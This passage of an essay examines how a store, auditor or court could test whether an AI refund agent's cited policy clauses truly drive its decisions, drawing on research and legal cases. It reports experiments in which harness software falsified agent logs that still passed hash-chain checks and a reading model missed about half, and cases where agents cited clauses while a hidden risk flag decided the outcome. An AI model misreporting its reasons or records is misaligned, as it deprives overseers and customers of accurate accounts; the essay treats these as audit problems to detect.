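The agent first compares the dates. The ledger now shows that the kettle is late, so the agent asks to refuse. This was enough in the original case, but here the gate rejects the request because both refusal routes for late returns also require an answer about the store's error. The program directs the agent to the message log, where it finds the message of day 28 and no reply. The agent still does not know whether the silence caused the delay, so it asks the customer. Suppose she answers that she had asked where to send the kettle and was waiting to hear. An employee then reads the messages and records that the store caused the delay.

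Only the two routes under clause 4.2 remain, and the employee must choose between them because the gate cannot. If she accepts the return, the program pays the refund and sends a notice that cites clause 4.2 and the unanswered message. If she refuses, the notice must cite the same clause and message, along with her reason. Either way, the customer learns the fact that the first refusal left out.

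The gate also prevents the worst result of the reruns, in which the agent refused the refund on day 20 because of the risk flag. When an unopened kettle is returned on day 20, no refusal route can succeed. If the agent tries to refuse, or just stops, the program issues the refund itself. The cited clause therefore controls the decision for an early return, and rerunning the case with and without the flag would give the same outcome because the flag is not a condition in any route.

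The store would have to change one part of PRIME, the ranking of conclusions. In PRIME, a completed route to a strong conclusion also permits weaker ones. That works for reports of software flaws, because a report that is ready for investigation must also have a description. But if the store ranked a refund above a refusal, a customer who qualified for a refund could be refused one. The store therefore has to leave the two outcomes unranked. Khosravi and Huo allow for unranked conclusions, and the proofs about the gate still hold, but their proof that completion finds the right conclusion does not cover this case, and none of their tests included it.

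### Who supplies the facts?

The flag could still affect the decision on a late return. If the model that judges the store's error can see the flag, it may be quicker to decide that the silence did not cause the delay. The ledger would then record every step needed for a refusal, and the notice would correctly cite clauses 4.1 and 4.2, but neither would show that the flag had influenced the decision through this finding.

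The store can make this harder by showing that model only the messages and dates. It could also require two judgments, as PRIME's researchers did, although two copies of the same model may make the same mistake. The store could still use counterfactual tests, but only on the one condition that a model judges.

Some facts come from the customer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested a guard of this type whose airline rules relied on the reason for cancelling that the customer gave in conversation, while its retail rules used the company's own order records. A gate can confirm that the customer gave an acceptable reason, but not that the reason was true. The kettle customer's claim that she was waiting for an answer has the same weakness. The store could check the claim against the wording of her message, or state in its rules that it believes customers on this point.

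A model can also distort the record by leaving facts out. An agent free to choose which facts to enter could enter the dates and ignore the message. Fixed routes prevent this, because the condition stays unknown until someone settles it. But a fixed check finds only what its author thought to look for. Suppose the customer never wrote, and returned the kettle late because the store's returns page was down for a week. A program that searches only the message log would record that the store made no error, and the gate would issue a refusal with complete and convincing evidence.

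### Which reading of the clause does the code fix?

Clause 4.1 is harder to program than it looks because "returned within 30 days" has at least three meanings. The customer might have to ask for the return, post the kettle, or get it back to the store by day 30. If her message on day 28 asked for a return, then on the first reading she was in time, the store owes her a refund under clause 4.1, and clause 4.2 never comes up. Whoever writes the date comparison chooses one of these readings for every customer, perhaps without realizing it.

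Researchers have made such choices by accident. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports an audit of software that labelled past conversations between customers and airline agents. One policy depended on whether the customer had "named" a reservation. The software counted only the exact six-character booking code, although customers usually describe the trip. If a customer said "New York" and the booking used the airport code JFK, the software treated the reservation as unnamed. A gate that used this software would often have been wrong, even though it applied the same test every time.

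Code can also leave a rule out or make it stricter. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned an airline policy into 16 rules that gave the right answer in 32 of 33 hand-written tests, but it omitted a ban on paying for flight changes with travel certificates. Two of the rules in LEANGUARD were deliberately stricter than the written policy, and they alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls that the guard stopped in the τ² tests. Those 164 calls may not have violated the written policy.

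Even careful definitions may not settle how software should apply a rule. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) examines a European limit on how long lorry drivers may drive, which digital devices in the vehicles help to enforce. The regulation defines terms such as "driving time", yet programmers still have to choose between readings, and the calculations have led to court cases in Spain, France and Germany. Different devices may apply the law differently if legislators leave this choice to programmers. Writing the law in a formal language would allow every device to apply it in the same way, but most drivers wouldn't be able to read it.

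A store is in an easier position than a legislature, because it writes both the policy and the code and can change either. Its policy staff should check the translation, even if they can't program. The software from AWS helps by linking each formal rule to the sentences it came from and scoring how much of the document the rules cover. Staff could then see that no rule came from clause 4.2. They would be less likely to notice that a rule treated "returned" as "received", since the rule would still be linked to the right sentence. Test cases, such as a kettle that the customer posts on day 29 and the store receives on day 32, are better for catching this kind of mistake.

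The store should also tell customers which reading it uses. A notice that cites clause 4.1 and adds "we count to the day you post the item" lets the customer check the date and dispute the reading. The decision record needs to include the versions of both the clause and the code, because a programmer could change the reading without changing the policy's wording.

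## How can an auditor test a cited justification?

Suppose a consumer agency sends an auditor to find out whether the store's refund agent bases its decisions on the clauses it cites. He can read the decision records, compare them with logs that the store does not control, and rerun the agent on altered cases. Reading the records is easiest, but he learns the least from it.

### What a decision record can show

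The four properties of a decision record that Brandes separates each need a different kind of check:

- Conformance (the right form): a program can check that every mandatory field has an entry and that the rule does not depend on evidence missing from the record.
- Adequacy (specific answers): someone has to read the record and judge whether a reader could use it to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it.
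- Fidelity (truth): the auditor needs outside evidence that the decider considered the listed evidence, applied the cited rule and made the record at the stated time.
- Merits (the right decision): someone has to apply the rule to the facts.

To see what a program can detect, Brandes wrote three fictional records and made 164 copies of them, each with one defect. A validator that compared the copies with a template rejected all 51 that lacked a mandatory section. It accepted the other 113, in which he had emptied a field, deleted a detail that this type of decision requires, or broken a link between two fields. It even accepted a record with all 19 of its main answers blank. Three further checks caught the defects in all 113, but Brandes designed both the defects and the checks, so these figures don't show how often such checks would find faults in real records.

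In one record that passed every check, Brandes rewrote the account of a disputed decision so that two dissents appeared as agreement. The record was complete and specific, but false. Another record that passed truthfully described a mistake. The rule covered changes to a clinical trial after enrolment began, but the software had applied it to an earlier change. A reader could find that error by comparing the dates. The auditor could find a refund refused on day 20 in the same way, but not the influence of a risk flag that the record omits.

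An auditor can find some weaknesses only by comparing many records. The sample records that came with Brandes's format covered five kinds of decision, and all five had identical text on how to challenge the outcome. If the refund agent gives the same vague sentence in thousands of refusals, a program that compares them will detect the repetition, even though each record would pass on its own.

### Claims that the store's own log cannot settle

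The store might claim that its agent always opens the customer's message log before it refuses a late return. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains when anyone can check such a claim. Before looking at any records, the parties must fix the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is fair" does not meet these conditions, but the claim about the message log could if it covered every late return refused in November and the message system kept its own list of who opened which log.

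A single refusal without a look-up contradicts the claim, provided the message system's list is complete. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs evidence that he has seen every refusal. If he can do neither, the verdict is "undecidable", and he should name the record that would have settled the matter.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a log written only by the audited party can never support such a claim. Applied to the store, the proof runs as follows:

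1. The store's log lists 500 refusals, and the agent opened the message log before each of them.
2. In one possible history, those were all the refusals. In another, there was one more, in which the agent skipped the look-up and the store's software left the refusal out.
3. The store's log is the same in both histories, so any method that reads only this log gives the same verdict for both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so a reliable method has to answer "undecidable".

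Sealing a log does not stop the software that writes it from recording false entries. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software that runs a coding agent falsify 28 records as it wrote them. It left out one of the model's replies in 14 records and invented a sentence in the other 14. Each record had a hash chain, in which every entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one. All 28 chains passed verification, because a chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them.

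In another test, one AI model that read the records carefully noticed only 49% of the altered ones and wrongly suspected 5% of the genuine ones. Dai and colleagues then kept a second log of the messages that passed between the software and the model. Comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

Records can be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects some replies from its model, such as those that request several actions at once, and it stores neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of 28 runs, although the records looked complete.

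A refused refund involves no payment, so the refund store's auditor can't check refusals against the payment system's records. He could instead use records from the web form that receives customers' requests or the mail server that sends the replies, if another team or company runs it. The model's provider may also have a copy of the calls. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the provider's stored calls matched the second log exactly. The auditor should compare the sources, looking for both requests without a recorded decision and decisions without a request.

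Even complete and accurate logs would show only that the agent opened the customer's message. The auditor has to rerun the agent to find out whether the message affected the decision.

### Changing the clause

In a hypothetical audit, the auditor collects 200 refusals in which the customer asked on day 34 and the agent cited clause 4.1. He changes the limit in the clause from 30 days to 45 and runs the cases again. Day 34 is now within the limit, so the agent should pay for any unopened item. It pays in 140 cases and still refuses in 60.

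He cannot conclude that the agent gave a false reason in those 60 cases. Some customers may have opened the goods, which clause 4.1 still excludes. The agent's instructions may mention "30 days" somewhere else. The agent may also have relied on the risk flag. The auditor finds seven opened items, then reruns the other 53 cases with the 45-day limit and without the flag. The agent now pays in 48 of them, and the remaining five need individual attention.

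In the 48 cases, the flag was enough for a refusal even when the return was in time. But lateness might have been enough too. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), a paper on interpreting neural networks, explains the difficulty: when either of two causes would produce an effect, removing just one of them changes nothing. The auditor therefore has to test the causes together as well as separately. With two possible causes, each case has four versions:

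| Version of the case | Only lateness matters | Only the flag matters | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day limit, flag | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 45-day limit, flag | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| 30-day limit, no flag | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| 45-day limit, no flag | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |

The auditor restores the 30-day limit and runs the 48 cases without the flag. The agent pays 18 of them, so the flag alone caused those refusals and the notices gave the wrong reason. It still refuses the other 30, where either reason was enough, so those notices were accurate but left one reason out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) discusses a toy program with two such pathways and recommends that, if the data cannot distinguish them, researchers report that either would suffice rather than picking one.

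The 140 refunds in the table don't show that lateness alone caused the refusals. The agent would pay under the 45-day limit if only lateness mattered, but also if it refuses only requests that are both late and flagged. To distinguish these, the auditor has to run those cases without the flag too. Each additional suspected cause doubles the number of versions, so ten causes would require 1,024 versions of every case. In practice, the auditor would have to concentrate on the most plausible causes.

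### Removing the cited fact

The refusals also cite the delivery date. If the auditor removes it, the agent can no longer tell whether a return is late, so it should defer the decision or ask for the date. Suppose it defers in 170 of the 200 cases and refuses in 30, still citing clause 4.1. Either it did not rely on the date in those 30 cases, or it found the date elsewhere. To rule out the second explanation, the auditor has to remove everything that reveals the date or that the return was late, including the courier's email and any message in which the customer apologises for being four days late.

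However, a missing date is unusual, and the agent may refuse incomplete requests. The auditor should also change the delivery date so that the same request falls on day 20. If the agent then pays, the date affected its decision.

The auditor can use the same method to test evidence that the notice left out. In the kettle case, the auditor can delete the unanswered message of day 28. If the agent refuses just as often with the message as without it, the message didn't affect the decision, even though clause 4.2 made it relevant. The message system's record of look-ups would show whether the agent had opened the message log.

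### Changing something irrelevant

The auditor next writes 1,000 pairs of refund requests. Each pair states the same facts, once in formal English and once in casual English. The agent decides each request once. It makes the same decision on both versions in 930 pairs, approves only the formal one in 46, and approves only the casual one in 24. The approval rate is therefore 2.2 percentage points higher for formal requests.

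McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 70 pairs with different outcomes. If style had no effect, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the auditor would expect about 35 of each. The test statistic is:

(46 − 24)² ÷ (46 + 24) = 484 ÷ 70 ≈ 6.9

If style had no effect, a value at least this high would occur about 0.9% of the time. An exact version of the test, which calculates the probability of each possible split, gives about 1.2%. Either result is fairly strong evidence that style matters.

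The result for style would be weaker evidence if the auditor had tested ten features and reported only the one that stood out. Arcuschin and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features they tested. With ten features, the threshold would be 0.5%, and the result for style would not meet it. The auditor could then test style alone on new pairs.

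A test that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) therefore reports the smallest effect its audit could have detected. An auditor who used only 50 pairs of requests would probably miss a gap of 2.2 points.

### Noise, faulty edits and silent updates

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how much agents' decisions vary when nothing changes. They ran medical agents repeatedly on 16 invented patient cases and compared the runs in pairs. The main model's decision differed in 8.7% of the comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution about controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had given the model no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

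Adjusting a model's settings does not always remove this noise. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most probable next word. This setting eliminated the disagreements in three of four models on the researchers' own computer, but disagreements remained in 2.3% of comparisons for a model they accessed through an online service.

The auditor should therefore rerun some cases unchanged. He chose the 200 cases for the clause test because the agent had refused them, and some were probably close calls that would come out differently on any rerun. If the agent pays 10 of the 200 under the original 30-day limit, about 10 of the 140 refunds under the 45-day limit might have happened anyway.

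Noise can account for most of an apparent effect. In a code review experiment in *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), adding a policy to the prompt moved DeepSeek's probability estimates by 0.174, while repeating an identical prompt moved them by 0.154.

Counting flips is also a poor way to find small effects. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no decision on a given case:

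expected flip rate = average disagreement between unchanged runs + (change in probability)²

If formal writing raised every customer's chance of a refund by 2.2 points, it would add only 0.022² to the flip rate, or about one flip in 2,000 pairs. The auditor could not detect this increase from the total number of flips. McNemar's test is better at detecting the effect because it compares the number of flips in each direction, but it can miss an effect that helps some customers and hurts others.

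A simple edit, such as changing "30" to "45", may also mislead the auditor, because a model can react to a policy's wording as well as its meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, moving a policy's exceptions to the front, without changing what it required, flipped up to 9.1 percentage points more verdicts than rerunning the same policy did. Making the policy more lenient flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction. So the auditor should test the original clause, the 45-day version, and a rewording that keeps the original meaning, such as "no later than thirty days after delivery".

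Rewriting a customer's request is riskier, because the model might also drop a fact. *RATE* (2024) offers a partial remedy: a model rewrites a text, then rewrites the result back into the original style. For a formal request, the auditor would compare the casual rewrite with the restored formal version, since both would contain the model's accidental changes. The auditor should also read a sample of the pairs.

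People also make such mistakes. In an early trial by Bellibatlu and colleagues, two results looked like effects of patients' demographics, but the researchers had to disregard them because one version's prompt contained extra wording.

Finally, the model may change during an audit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found 37 suspected changes across 29 model services from seven providers. Most of the changes were in models with public weights, which users might expect to be stable. If the auditor tested the 30-day policy one week and the 45-day policy the next, a model update in between could look like an effect of the clause. He should run the cases for both versions in random order and record when each one ran.

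The auditor should also run a fixed set of cases at the start and end of the audit to check whether the model has changed. Borderline cases are best for this, because a small change in the model is more likely to affect them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses such inputs to detect updates with few tokens and without access to the model's internals.

### From the system to one customer

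The 1,000 pairs are evidence about the agent, but they don't prove that a particular casual writer lost her refund because of her style. The 24 pairs that favoured casual writers suggest how many of the 46 that favoured formal writers arose by chance. Perhaps the other 22 were due to style, but nobody can tell which ones they were.

To learn about one customer, the auditor has to run that customer's case many times in each version, as Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend. Suppose the agent refuses in 98 of 100 runs of the kettle case with the risk flag and in 4 of 100 runs without it. The flag then almost certainly caused the original refusal.

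If the figures are 90 and 60, the flag clearly matters, but the customer would probably have been refused anyway. Assuming the flag never helps a customer, it accounts for only 30 of every 90 refusals. This result is a good reason for the store to decide her case again without the flag, but it does not show that the flag caused her refusal.

The auditor should compare the agent's actions across runs as well as its decisions. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran agents several times on invented cases about faulty financial data. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84% of the cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, it quarantined a faulty trade record each time but called the tool for alerting a human only once. Similarly, two runs of the kettle case could both end in a refusal even though the agent opened the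 message log in only one.

### What an outside auditor needs

A customer can't run these tests through the store's chat window, because she cannot change its policy or hide her risk flag. An outside auditor needs a test copy of the agent that cannot send real payments or emails. To reproduce November's decisions, he also needs the store to have kept:

- the returns policy and the agent's instructions, in the versions that applied
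- the exact model version and the settings that the store sent to it
- the code for the agent's tools and for any program that checks or interprets its answers
- the information that the tools returned, including messages and risk flags
- every attempt at a decision, including failed ones, with the model's full output

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the policy version at every step the agent takes. This would matter if the store changed clause 4.1 while a customer was waiting for an answer.

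Khatchadourian's records show why the other items matter. His logs gave a temperature of zero for the Anthropic models, but the software had never sent them that setting. When the software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it entered the last option on its list, and the logs did not distinguish these entries from real decisions. If a refund system had the same fault and listed "refuse" last, it could record refusals that the agent never made, and a program that then added a clause to the notice would be justifying a software error.

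The auditor also has to decide whether the agent should search live data in a rerun. Today's message log includes the kettle customer's complaint, which did not exist when the agent refused her. A saved copy of November's data avoids this problem. But if the store saved only the original search results, the agent may search for something else in the rerun and find nothing. A copy of the whole message log and order record is more reliable, but it contains more personal data, so the store would have to limit who can see it and for how long.

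Before the tests begin, the auditor and the store should agree on what would count as a failure, such as more than five unexplained refusals in 200. They should also check that the test copy reproduces most of the original decisions when nothing has been changed. If it doesn't, the store may have supplied a different model or incomplete data. If the provider has withdrawn the model the store used in November, the auditor can test its replacement, but may have to report that the cause of November's refusals can't be determined.

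## How much room for judgment remains, and whose judgment must it be?

An auditor's tests can show that lateness led the agent to refuse the kettle refund. They would explain less about a refusal under clause 4.2, which lets the store choose whether to give a refund when its own error caused the delay. A customer who reads "refused under clause 4.2" doesn't learn why the store decided against her.

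### Explaining a choice

Suppose an employee finds that the store's silence caused the delay, but refuses the refund anyway. A fuller notice might read: "You returned the kettle four days late because we did not answer your message. We are still refusing the refund because we have stopped selling this model and cannot resell yours." The customer can reply that the kettle is still on the store's website, or that the store caused the delay and should refund her even if the model is discontinued. Giving this reason also commits the store, in Schauer's sense, to refusing the next late return of a discontinued item.

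The notice should also account for similar cases. If the store accepted a toaster on day 36 last month after ignoring a customer's message, the employee has to explain how the kettle is different. The employee could say that the store no longer sells the kettle, but if it no longer sold the toaster either, the refusal would look arbitrary even though clause 4.2 permits it.

Some choices are hard to explain because the decider is unsure which factor should matter more. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, Cox argues that humans as well as machines struggle to explain decisions, especially when judges do not know what they ought to do (Frazier and Cox, 2026). The decider can still write an honest notice by admitting that the case was close and naming the factor that tipped it.

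### Rules, standards and closed minds

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as the 30-day limit, settles most of the question in advance, while a standard, such as "misuse", leaves more of it to whoever applies the clause. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules make most sense for situations that come up often. Late returns are common, so the store might reasonably tell its agent to use clause 4.2 for returns up to seven days late and refuse later ones.

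If the store were a British public authority, the law would allow this guideline as long as the store remained willing to consider exceptions. An authority that refuses to consider them "fetters" its discretion. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). The government could make grants towards new equipment but had a policy of refusing them for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the policy. Lord Reid wrote that an authority dealing with many similar applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, if it will still listen to "anyone with something new to say". British Oxygen lost because officials had listened to its arguments.

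Australia has put a similar idea into statute. Under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act, an official misuses a discretionary power by applying a rule or policy without regard to the merits of the particular case. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) cites the law scholar Yee-Fui Ng's view that British and Australian courts could apply the doctrine to an official who relies too heavily on software, and that American law has no equivalent. American agencies can settle more questions by general rule. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court let the government decide many disability claims from a table of age, education, work experience and physical ability, although claimants could still argue that the table did not fit them.

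None of these cases binds a shop, but they suggest how its agent could use a guideline fairly. Suppose the store's returns page is down for ten days and a customer returns a kettle on day 40. Code that enforces the seven-day guideline will refuse her. To stay open to exceptions, the store has to tell her about the guideline, invite her to explain why it should not apply, and give her explanation to someone with authority to depart from it, rather than to a second copy of the same code.

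### The same request, different answers

In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) tested what AI agents do when a returns policy allows several answers. They built 40 return requests around ambiguities in Amazon's published policy, such as what counts as "unused condition". They combined each request with ten customer personalities, making 400 scenarios, and had another model play the customer. A conversation could end in one of seven ways, including a full refund, a partial refund, a refusal, a replacement or referral to a person.

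The four models tested (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B) all reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. These figures overstate how much the models disagree, because four answers are less likely to match than two. In a smaller sample of 98 scenarios, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed 21.1% of the time.

The models also often gave different answers to the same scenario. When the same scenarios were run three times, two runs of GPT-4.1 matched 69.5% of the time, but two runs of GPT-5 matched only 34.2%. A customer who disliked GPT-5's answer would have had good odds of getting a different one by asking again. Part of the variation came from the simulated customer, whose replies also changed between runs.

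People might not do much better. Two human annotators listed the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests and disagreed substantially. The researchers chose the requests for their ambiguity, so the results do not describe ordinary returns. Newer models may be more consistent, but they still cannot find an answer that the policy does not contain.

A citation would do little to expose this inconsistency, because the agent could ground what it told the customer in the policy whichever way the case went. The model acting as judge gave GPT-5's use of the policy during conversations an average score of at least 4.83 out of 5, whether the agent granted, refused or referred the request.

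The manner the researchers assigned to the agents also affected the outcomes, although it was not part of the policy. Agents with a "direct" manner refused most often in all four models, while "very helpful" ones refused least. A store that changed its agent's tone to suit a marketing campaign could therefore change how many refunds it pays, and every notice could still cite a suitable clause. The customer's personality also had a slight effect, with neurotic and extraverted customers doing better than average and agreeable ones worse.

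The judge's scores improved in 14 of 16 comparisons when Borkakoty and colleagues added text that resolved the ambiguities. Putting a binding instruction in the agent's prompt worked less well on average, which they think is because it forced outcomes that contradicted the model's own reasoning. The store would probably do better to explain in clause 4.2 what its discretion is for than to leave the clause vague and give its agent secret instructions.

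### Catch-all clauses and mechanical refusals

A duty to cite clauses makes some decisions easier to defend than others. The agent needs two dates to refuse the kettle refund under clause 4.1, but granting it under clause 4.2 requires a finding about the store's error and a reason for using discretion. If the store penalises weak citations, refusing is safer, and agents may stop using clause 4.2.

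The Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as 'Arbitrary' Intelligence* describes software in Arkansas that assessed how much care disabled patients needed. The software reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". That entry may well have been accurate, but anyone who met the patient would have seen that it was a bad reason to cut the care.

The opposite risk is that the agent cites clause 4.3, on misuse, whenever a case is awkward, much as Facebook cited one broad section for all its removals. The store would keep its discretion, but nobody outside the store could see how that discretion was used.

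The store can watch for both problems by counting how often the agent cites each clause. Suppose 6% of late returns led to a refund under clause 4.2 before the citation requirement and 1% do so afterwards. If refusals under clause 4.1 rose by the same amount, the agent is probably applying the rule mechanically. If refusals under clause 4.3 rose instead, it is probably using that clause as a catch-all. A mechanical refusal is easier to correct because it gives the customer a precise reason, which she can answer with clause 4.2, whereas she has no good answer to "misuse". A store that cannot avoid both problems should therefore prefer a firm rule and an employee who can make exceptions.

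It could also require the agent to check recent decisions under clause 4.2 and, when departing from a similar one, name the fact that makes the new case different. This would have caught the refusal of the kettle after the toaster was approved. However, the agent could then copy an earlier mistake, as Yao and colleagues' refund experiments suggest.

Requiring a reason only for departures has a subtler drawback. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) carries the abstract of an essay by the law professor Thomas A. Smith about people advised by a machine that is reliably better than they are. Deferring to it is often rational each time. But if an institution asks for justification only from those who depart from the machine's recommendation, Smith argues, years of sound deference may erode the abilities on which human control depends. Requiring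 reasons only for departures from precedent would similarly favour following it. The store could reduce this bias by also requiring a reason for a random sample of the decisions that followed past cases.

A store can also refer close cases to a person. The agents in *DRIP-R* did this in 16% of scenarios, and their use of the policy deteriorated less towards the end of those conversations than in ones that led to a refund. Referral takes time and money, so it makes most sense when the facts leave a choice. It achieves nothing if the employee approves whatever the agent suggests.

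### Nevada's drafted rulings

Nevada has gone further than most governments in having AI write decisions for a person to approve. When someone appeals a ruling on unemployment benefits there, an official called a referee holds a hearing and writes a decision. In August 2024, the state approved a contract with Google for a tool that would draft the decision from the hearing and the documents. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the tool was meant to look up Nevada's unemployment law and past appeals. Past outcomes could therefore sway the drafts, as they did in the refund experiments.

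The launch took longer than the state expected. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported in March 2026 that the department responsible planned to start using the tool in the coming weeks. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said staff had fixed both problems. *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece in the same outlet, describes the tool as already rolled out. The department does not appear to have published results from live appeals.

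Before the tool launched, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), credited it with cutting decision time by up to 75% and significantly improving consistency. Those results can only have come from tests or estimates, and the entry does not explain how anyone measured consistency.

The tool may also save less time than it first appears. Officials said it could produce a ruling in five minutes, but a referee's review adds 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35. Without AI, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several hours, so the tool could save a lot of time on complicated appeals but add time to the simplest ones.

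The contract requires at least nine in ten of the tool's decisions to be correct, as judged by state workers. If the tool drafted 1,000 rulings and only just met that target, the referees would have to find the 100 bad drafts. A claimant can appeal to a review board and then a court, but courts generally accept the earlier findings of fact. A mistake that the referee misses, such as a misheard answer in the transcript, could therefore be hard to correct later.

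Nevada's procedure as first announced, which Pasquale quotes from Gizmodo's reporter, also had the asymmetry that worries Smith. A referee who agreed with the draft would sign it, while one who disagreed would have to revise it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. Investigating disagreements is a sensible way to find faults in the software, but it gives a busy referee a reason to sign and misses the cases in which the referee agreed with a wrong draft.

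### Must the official think the case through?

Pasquale argues that many public decisions need a person to work out the reasons, not just sign them. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes decisions, such as a ticket based on video of a car running a red light, as long as people can appeal to a person within a reasonable time. A refusal under clause 4.1 would probably fall within that exception, but an appeal over unemployment benefits would not, because it may depend on whether a witness is believable.

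His main authority is *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), an Australian case about a bridge to Hindmarsh Island. Aboriginal women had objected that the bridge would damage a sacred place, but did not want to disclose their beliefs publicly. The minister, Robert Tickner, banned the bridge for 25 years, relying on a summary instead of personally considering some of the key material. The statute required him to "consider" the representations people had made. Justice Burchett held that this meant he had to "apply his own mind" to the issues. Staff could help him find out what the documents contained, but he could not simply adopt their view of what the arguments were worth. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the representations.

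When the court set the ban aside, the women lost the protection the minister had given them, so a duty to exercise judgment does not always help the weaker party.

Australian courts have sometimes inferred from the time available that a minister did not think enough. In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration* (2017), the minister had at most 43 minutes to consider more than 700 pages of material on whether to cancel two people's visas, which the Federal Court found was too little. Pasquale would not require a minister to read every page, only the core arguments and the points that could decide the case. In *Plaintiff M1* (2022), Australia's High Court warned judges against using phrases such as "active intellectual process" as a cover for deciding the merits themselves. It said that the attention a representation needs depends on its length, clarity and relevance.

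A Nevada referee with 10 minutes has less time than the minister, but if she held the hearing, she has already heard the witnesses and knows what they disputed. She may need only a few minutes to notice that a draft has left out the claimant's best point. A second official who sees only the draft would need much longer.

The obvious reply to Pasquale is that officials have signed other people's drafts for generations. *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk* explains why nobody objects when judges do this. A court's opinion is a message from the institution, so it matters little who wrote the words if the people with authority endorse them. American administrative law is similar. In 1936, in an earlier round of the *Morgan* litigation, the U.S. Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence first. Challengers can seldom enforce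 the duty to hear, because the 1941 *Morgan* ruling shields officials from most questions about how they decided.

Pasquale answers that clerks apply legal reasoning to a world they have lived in, whereas a generative model only predicts the next word and cannot grasp what losing would mean for a claimant. This is the weaker half of his argument, because a description of how a model produces text does not show that its drafts are bad, and nobody tests clerks for empathy before trusting their memos. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (2026), which defends human adjudication, acknowledges the objection that human decisions are also often opaque and justified after the fact. The experiments with judges support that objection. Others go further and argue that brains are as inaccessible as language models, so the law needs no extra duty to explain AI decisions. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't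 preclude legal explainability* partly defends that argument, but reads it as a call for institutions robust enough to guard against overreliance on machines.

The stronger part of Pasquale's answer is that the decider must engage with the case, whoever wrote the draft. This duty already applies to human drafts, but AI makes it more likely that nobody has fulfilled it. When a minister signs a memo unread, at least one official has usually read the file, can answer questions about it, and might have objected. But if a referee signs an AI draft unread, it may be that no person has compared the draft with the evidence.

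### What American agencies may have to show

Two essays from a symposium on AI and the Administrative Procedure Act discuss what a court would require of an agency that uses such drafts. The act does not govern Nevada's department, which is subject to state law and constitutional due process, but state courts often ask similar questions.

In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping sets out three requirements. The model's decisions must fit the evidence. Its explanations must be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result, and they must match the process the model actually followed. Ping draws the last requirement from *Chenery*.

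Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, is one possible way to meet these requirements. The user can supply a worked example, add an instruction such as "think step-by-step", or have the model split the problem into smaller ones and solve the easiest first. Early studies on arithmetic and logic problems found that this improved accuracy and reduced invented facts. Later studies, as Ping recounts, found that it can encourage confirmation bias, that models sometimes reason well and then change course at the last step, and that they struggle to choose between several valid lines of argument. This last weakness matters most for a permissive clause. The written steps can also make the remaining invented facts harder to detect, because they raise the model's confidence throughout. Ping concludes that the method is not ready to solve the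 problem.

This seems right about faithfulness, but Ping's third requirement is probably stricter than what courts enforce. *Chenery* is mainly about timing. If the model writes its steps before its answer and the agency adopts them in its decision, they are on time even if they don't reflect how the model reached its result. The requirement is better understood as what an agency should want from its software than as a prediction about lawsuits.

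In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis look at rulemaking, in which an agency issues general regulations after inviting public comments. They consider the extreme case, where a model chooses the policy, writes the justification and answers the comments, and a person approves the result. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, proposed something close to this. Its proposal allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule and 0.01 seconds for each comment.

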